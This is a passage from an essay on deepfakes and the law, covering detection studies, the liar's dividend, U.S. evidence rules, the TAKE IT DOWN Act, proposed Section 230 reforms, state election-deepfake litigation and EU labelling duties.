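In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half were real, and the researchers had made the rest with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5 percent correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognised 63.45 percent of the real clips and called the rest, more than a third, AI-generated. Many also misjudged their ability. The lowest-scoring quarter predicted they would get 59 percent right but got 45 percent.

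Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found much the same in *Synthetic Realities*, where 87 viewers were right 60 percent of the time. The viewers recognised 64 percent of real clips overall but only about 48 percent of real nature scenes. For other media, Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found accuracy mostly close to chance, though people did somewhat better with voices than with images or text.

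These figures do not mean that a third of voters would dismiss a genuine video of a scandal. The video researchers asked participants to look for AI, which invites suspicion, and showed them scenes with no famous faces, sound or news source. But the results suggest that people often cannot settle a dispute over whether a clip is genuine by looking at it. They then have to rely on other things, such as whom they trust, so bias can affect their judgement more. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that partisanship affected people's judgements of authentic political videos more than of fabricated ones.

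### Denials outside the laboratory

Some well-documented denials have failed. In 2023 a leaked recording caught the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men giving controversial views on the 2018 revolution and on leading politicians. Ardol posted a statement claiming that his opponents had made the recording with AI, and argued that anyone could now imitate a voice. Later investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's post and classed 91.4 percent as distrustful and 1.9 percent as trusting.

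The reasons people gave in popular replies are informative, even though the replies are not a representative sample and many of these people already disliked Ardol. Some argued that AI could not have produced the overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes in the recording. That argument was sensible in 2023 but gets weaker as the technology improves.

A denial also failed in an American court. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with its Autopilot system on. His family sued and wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements, including a 2016 claim that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, arguing that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid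 responsibility for what they had really said. She tentatively ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case in 2024.

Doubts can also spread when nobody is trying to escape blame. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) mention a video in which Donald Trump conceded the 2020 election. Trump had shared it himself, yet in January 2021 some of his supporters suggested that it was a deepfake. This comes from the same suspicion of genuine recordings as the liar's dividend, but it isn't an example of one because there was no accusation to deny. Schiff and colleagues note a more serious case in Gabon, where a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

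Officials can also mistake a real video for a fake. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye." Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

Cases like these cannot show how often false denials succeed. If everyone believes a false denial, nobody records it as false, so the known cases are mostly denials that failed. Better checking would expose more false denials, but *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025), a Tech Policy Press review of cases handled by a rapid-response network that the human rights group WITNESS leads, reports that the capacity to detect AI fakes still lags behind the technology.

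### Alleged deepfakes in court

Courts can test a denial more carefully than social media users can, but American federal courts have no special rule for alleged deepfakes. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The other side can then tell the jury that the recording might be fake.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c). Under it, anyone who calls a recording an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence that could support that finding. If they did, the party offering the recording would have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not genuine. A bare denial like the one in the Tesla case would not be enough to trigger this stricter test.

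In 2025 the committee decided to hold this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. In August 2025 the judiciary published a different proposal, Rule 707, which covers the reliability of evidence acknowledged to be machine-generated and so would not settle whether a recording is a deepfake. A federal rule usually takes effect more than two years after publication, so in December 2026 judges still decide these disputes under the general rule.

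### The case for scepticism

Jeffrey Westling, then at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* (2019) that society would probably adapt. People have long lived with doctored photographs without giving up on photography. They learned to consider where a picture came from and whether other evidence supported it, and he expected them to treat video the same way.

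The invented bribery example shows why this could work. Suppose a witness also comes forward, independently of the video, and the viewer thinks this is ten times more likely if the politician is guilty than if innocent. Her belief in the politician's guilt then rises from 80 percent to about 98, nearly what it would have been if deepfakes had not made the video less convincing.

Sceptics can also point out that politicians were dismissing genuine evidence before most people had heard of deepfakes. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said that some pictures of police violence in Catalonia were "fake photos". The same year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them.

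Westling's argument works best for public events, which usually have several witnesses and cameras. It is weaker for private ones, where the only evidence of what a boss or partner did may be a single recording. The experiments support a modest version of the liar's dividend for politicians, who can benefit from false denials, but researchers have not shown that deepfakes are the main reason.

### Do warnings make it worse?

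Chesney and Citron's most distinctive prediction was that educating the public about deepfakes would increase the dividend. In 2020, Ternovski and colleagues tested part of this prediction by showing some videos below a short warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

In one experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the real clip and others saw a deepfake of it. Warning people about deepfakes made them more suspicious of both clips and no better at telling them apart. In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who thought it was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent. It also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the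 share who accepted that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

Ternovski and colleagues showed that a general warning about deepfakes can make people reject a real recording, which is the first step in Chesney and Citron's argument. They did not test whether a politician could exploit that doubt, and a warning directly above a video is much more pointed than a news story someone read last month.

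Other kinds of education may avoid this problem. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons, including a game and practice with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. However, the study used still images, and several lessons taught people to look for visible errors, which better generators may stop making.

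Most of the remedies *Deep Fakes* considers, from lawsuits and prosecutions to sanctions, target people who make or spread fakes and do little about a politician who calls a real recording fake. Provenance records could help prove that a recording is genuine, and appeals could restore one that a platform has wrongly removed. But the reasonable-steps condition might help the liar, who could report the recording as a deepfake to a platform with legal reasons to remove it. Chesney and Citron also wanted to warn the public about deepfakes, but by their own reasoning a successful warning makes false denials more believable.

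## Which of their proposals became law?

Citron took the article's ideas to Congress before the *California Law Review* published it. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019. In *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Citron (2019) said that her statement grew out of her research with Chesney. She explained the liar's dividend, opposed a ban on the technology and asked Congress to make Section 230 immunity depend on reasonable moderation. She said that anyone who educates the public about deepfakes should also warn about the liar's dividend.

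Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, doubted that anyone could define "reasonableness". According to Courthouse News (2019), Citron replied that tort law does this, since negligence is built on reasonableness. The technology blog Techdirt, in *Congress Now Creating A Moral Panic Around Deepfakes*, attacked her claim that current law gave platforms "no incentive" to deal with destructive deepfakes, and Above the Law made a similar criticism. Her wording did go too far, as she conceded in her next sentence.

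Citron testified again in October 2019, before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. She told the University of Virginia School of Law, where she now teaches, that she began working in earnest with congressional staff around this time. She contributed to the SAFE TECH Act, a bill from Senators Mark Warner, Mazie Hirono and Amy Klobuchar. This is the clearest documented case of her influence on a bill, but it differs from the article's proposal. The bill would remove platforms' immunity from certain claims, such as those under civil rights, antitrust and cyberstalking laws, even if they had behaved reasonably. Congress has not passed it. According to her University of Virginia School of Law faculty profile, *Danielle Citron*, she also advised the White House Gender Policy Council under President Biden.

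Lawmakers therefore knew of the article's ideas. But others were proposing similar laws, and statutes rarely cite the scholarship behind them, so a law's resemblance to the article does not prove that the article influenced it.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main federal law on deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced and President Trump signed in May 2025. It creates new crimes and requires platforms to remove intimate images.

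The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". A forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person. If it shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove three things:

- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- it does not show a matter of public concern
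- publishing it caused harm, or the publisher meant it to

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For a forgery that depicts a minor it is three years, and prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to gratify someone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to frighten or extort someone is also a crime.

These offences resemble what Chesney and Citron wanted, because they target a specific harm rather than the technology. Someone who makes an intimate deepfake and never publishes or threatens to publish it commits no crime under the Act. But the definition of a forgery may leave a gap, because a publisher who stamps "fake" across a video could argue that nobody would mistake it for a real one.

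The removal duty took effect a year after the offences did. A victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), notes that it is still unclear what those efforts must include. The duty covers most sites and apps that host users' posts, but not email or broadband providers.

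When enforcement began in May 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make one. The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. The companies appeared to have no removal process, and they risk civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC said in the letters that it had not formally found that they had broken the law.

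Critics fear that people will use the removal process to take down lawful material. The law professor Jess Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's text partly supports her. Its public-concern exception applies to the criminal offences but does not appear in the removal rules. Platforms risk a penalty for wrongly keeping an image up but can't be sued for wrongly removing one in good faith. The Act gives whoever posted the image no right to contest its removal and doesn't require complainants to swear that their requests are true. Even Citron's own organisation, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which welcomed the new offences, warned that the removal process was open to misuse.

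Supporters reply that victims need a quick remedy that does not depend on the platform's goodwill. The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy, in *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, describes the duty as important for empowering victims and compelling platforms to act. This argument is strong for private people, because nude pictures of them seldom add anything to public debate. It is weaker for adult performers, who could have lawful work removed after a false complaint, and for news reports that include nudity. A right of appeal, which Chesney and Citron wanted platforms to offer, would reduce this damage without slowing the first removal.

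The removal duty differs from the reasonable-steps condition in what it requires and who enforces it. The woman in the earlier example, whose anonymous tormentor posted an intimate deepfake, can now have the video removed within two days without finding out who made it. If the platform ignores her, the FTC can penalise it, but she cannot sue it for defamation or emotional distress, which the 2019 proposal might have allowed. That proposal also concerned a platform's general practices, whereas the Act requires it to act only on the images that victims report. The Act doesn't require platforms to keep records that could help her identify the maker, and it doesn't cover non-intimate deepfakes, such as one that shows someone taking a bribe.

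### Tying Section 230 to a duty of care

The *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) would add some of what the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out. Representatives Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025. A platform would keep its immunity under subsection (c)(1) only if it had a reasonable process for dealing with cyberstalking and intimate privacy violations, including intimate deepfakes. At a minimum, the platform would have to:

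- try to prevent this abuse, as far as practicable
- run the notice-and-removal process, extended to cyberstalking
- keep the data that victims need for legal proceedings
- remove or block content that a court has found unlawful

Regulators could add other requirements. According to Deseret News' *Reps. Maloy and Auchincloss introduce Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), the bill builds on the 2025 Act but makes a platform's legal protection depend on its conduct.

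The Auchincloss-Maloy bill is very close to the revised proposal that Citron published in 2023. It covers the same kinds of abuse and has similar duties on reporting, record-keeping and court rulings. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, *Auchincloss, Maloy introduce bipartisan bill carving out bots & deepfakes* (2025), Citron called it "the bill that we need to protect civil rights and liberties online." Her endorsement and the similar text make her influence likely, but neither shows that she helped draft it.

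The bill leaves out most of the safeguards in the 2019 article. It has no sunset clause, cap on damages or protection against suits meant to silence speech. But it improves on the TAKE IT DOWN Act by requiring people to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are the victim or are acting for the victim.

The bill goes further than Citron did in one respect. It would treat a platform as a developer of content, and so deny it immunity, if the platform solicited or encouraged the content or used a generative model to make it. Citron wanted to remove immunity from sites that deliberately solicit or encourage intimate abuse, but the bill's definition would apply to every kind of content. A restaurant site that invites reviews could have to argue in court that it had not "encouraged" a defamatory one.

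The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. In July 2026, the *Deepfake Liability Act* page on a tracker run by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group, still listed the bill's introduction as the latest action. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Election deepfakes in court

States have gone further than Congress on political deepfakes, and federal judges have blocked several of their laws. The leading case began when Christopher Kohls made a video that used an AI-generated voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that altering a voice this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). California then passed two laws, and Kohls challenged both.

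One of them, AB 2839, covered realistic fakes of candidates or officials doing or saying things they never did or said, if the fake was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered some fakes about voting machines, ballots and election officials. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer.

In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found the law unconstitutional in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). It applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by subject, speaker and viewpoint. For instance, the law prohibited fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. The court accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the state had not chosen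 the least restrictive way to do so.

Defamation law requires harm to someone's reputation, and fraud requires that someone relied on a lie and was harmed as a result. AB 2839 required only that harm was likely, and it let people who had not been harmed sue. The disclaimer was also a problem because it would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and the court remarked that a compulsory label "would kill the joke." The law was also too vague. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so nobody could predict whether it would harm the candidate. At the hearing, California's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody.

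The court suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could target lies that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates harmed by unprotected false speech. This is close to Chesney and Citron's view that broad laws would fail but laws tied to recognised harms might survive. The opinion supports their legal forecast but does not cite them, so it is not evidence of their influence.

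The ruling also shows that narrowing a law can create a problem, because the court treated covering only fakes that damage candidates as viewpoint discrimination. A law is safer if it depends on an injury that courts already recognise, such as keeping someone from voting.

The court was more optimistic about remedies than Chesney and Citron were. It pointed to privacy, copyright and defamation claims as less restrictive alternatives, though these are often useless against an anonymous or foreign maker. It also trusted fact-checking and counter-speech, although California's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter them. The injunction protects only Kohls and the other named plaintiffs.

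The second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. The same court ruled in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that Section 230 overrides the law. The ruling supports Chesney and Citron's decision to ask Congress, rather than the states, to change platforms' legal duties.

Minnesota's law has lasted longer, but no appeals court has decided whether it is constitutional. The 2023 text, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), made it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown. It applied to people who knew or reasonably should have known the item was a deepfake. Prosecutors must also prove an intent to harm a candidate or influence the result, according to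 MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025, a federal judge refused to block it. Their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in *Kohls v. Ellison* that the judge found the law did not cover Kohls's videos because he had labelled them as parody. The Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency.

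Elon Musk's X Corp. brought a separate challenge. Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, reports that a judge denied X an early ruling because the company had not shown that the law could harm it. MediaPost adds that the judge rejected X's Section 230 claim without deciding its First Amendment claim. X amended its case, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss that version too.

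Other states have lost in court. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law against "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the judge found the law discriminated by content and speaker. Montana banned AI-generated content meant to deceive voters within 60 days of an election. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) describes the case there, which concerned campaign material showing three candidates holding pride flags. In September 2026 a judge ruled for the political committee accused of breaking that law, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

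These rulings support half of the article's forecast. Broad election laws have failed in court, but Minnesota's remains in force because its challengers acted too late or could not show harm. The courts have therefore not yet shown that a narrower law can survive a constitutional challenge.

### Other measures

State laws against intimate deepfakes are now common, and most face less constitutional risk than election laws because they protect private people from a recognised harm. Minnesota's 2026 "nudification" law forbids website operators and software developers to let users create realistic fake nudes of identifiable people. Unlike the laws Chesney and Citron favoured, it regulates the tool and applies even if nobody publishes the image. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that legislators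 approved it by 197 votes to 1. Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok image generator, sued on free speech grounds. A district judge refused to block the law, but the Eighth Circuit put it on hold in October 2026 while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The federal DEFIANCE Act would let victims of intimate deepfakes sue the people responsible, with damages starting at $150,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns*. The money would make it easier to find a lawyer, but victims would still have to identify the maker. In September 2026, the FTC asked whether it should update its impersonation rule to address advertising practices that help scammers, Newsroom America reports.

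| What Chesney and Citron proposed or considered | Later measure | Status | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil claims against makers | DEFIANCE Act | The Senate passed it in January 2026 | Resemblance only |
| Criminal law against harmful fakes | State intimate-deepfake laws, starting with Virginia's in 2019 | Most states have one. Minnesota's law on nudification tools is on hold | Citron helped draft a 2014 Maryland law on real nude images. For deepfake laws, resemblance only |
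| FTC action on commercial deception | Rule against impersonating governments and businesses | In force since 2024 | Resemblance only |
| FCC, which seemed to lack power over social media | 2024 ruling that robocalls with AI voices need the recipient's consent | In force, but covers telephone calls and not online posts | Divergence: the FCC used a power the article had not focused on |
| FEC disclosure rules for political advertisers | 2024 statement that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation also covers AI | The FEC declined to write a new rule | Divergence: no new disclosure duty |
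| Sanctions for foreign disinformation | Executive Order 13848 on election interference | Used in December 2024 against a Moscow group accused of using AI to make disinformation | Resemblance only |

The sanctions order comes closest to what the article firmly recommended. President Trump signed it in September 2018, two months after Chesney and Citron posted their draft. It declares a national emergency over foreign interference in elections and covers deceptive acts by foreign governments, even without hacking. The Treasury also accused the Moscow group of manipulating a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. But the order covers only elections, while Chesney and Citron wanted the emergency to cover false information in American politics more generally.

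### Labels in the European Union

The European Union has made labels compulsory, an option that Chesney and Citron barely explored outside political advertising. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that supply generative AI must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For obviously artistic or satirical work, they can do this in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators had already agreed in May to give suppliers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

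The disclosure duty does not reach many of the people most likely to do harm. It exempts personal, non-professional use, so it does not apply to a teenager who makes an intimate deepfake of a classmate at home. A foreign agent or a fraudster can ignore it, and may benefit if viewers assume that anything without a label is real.
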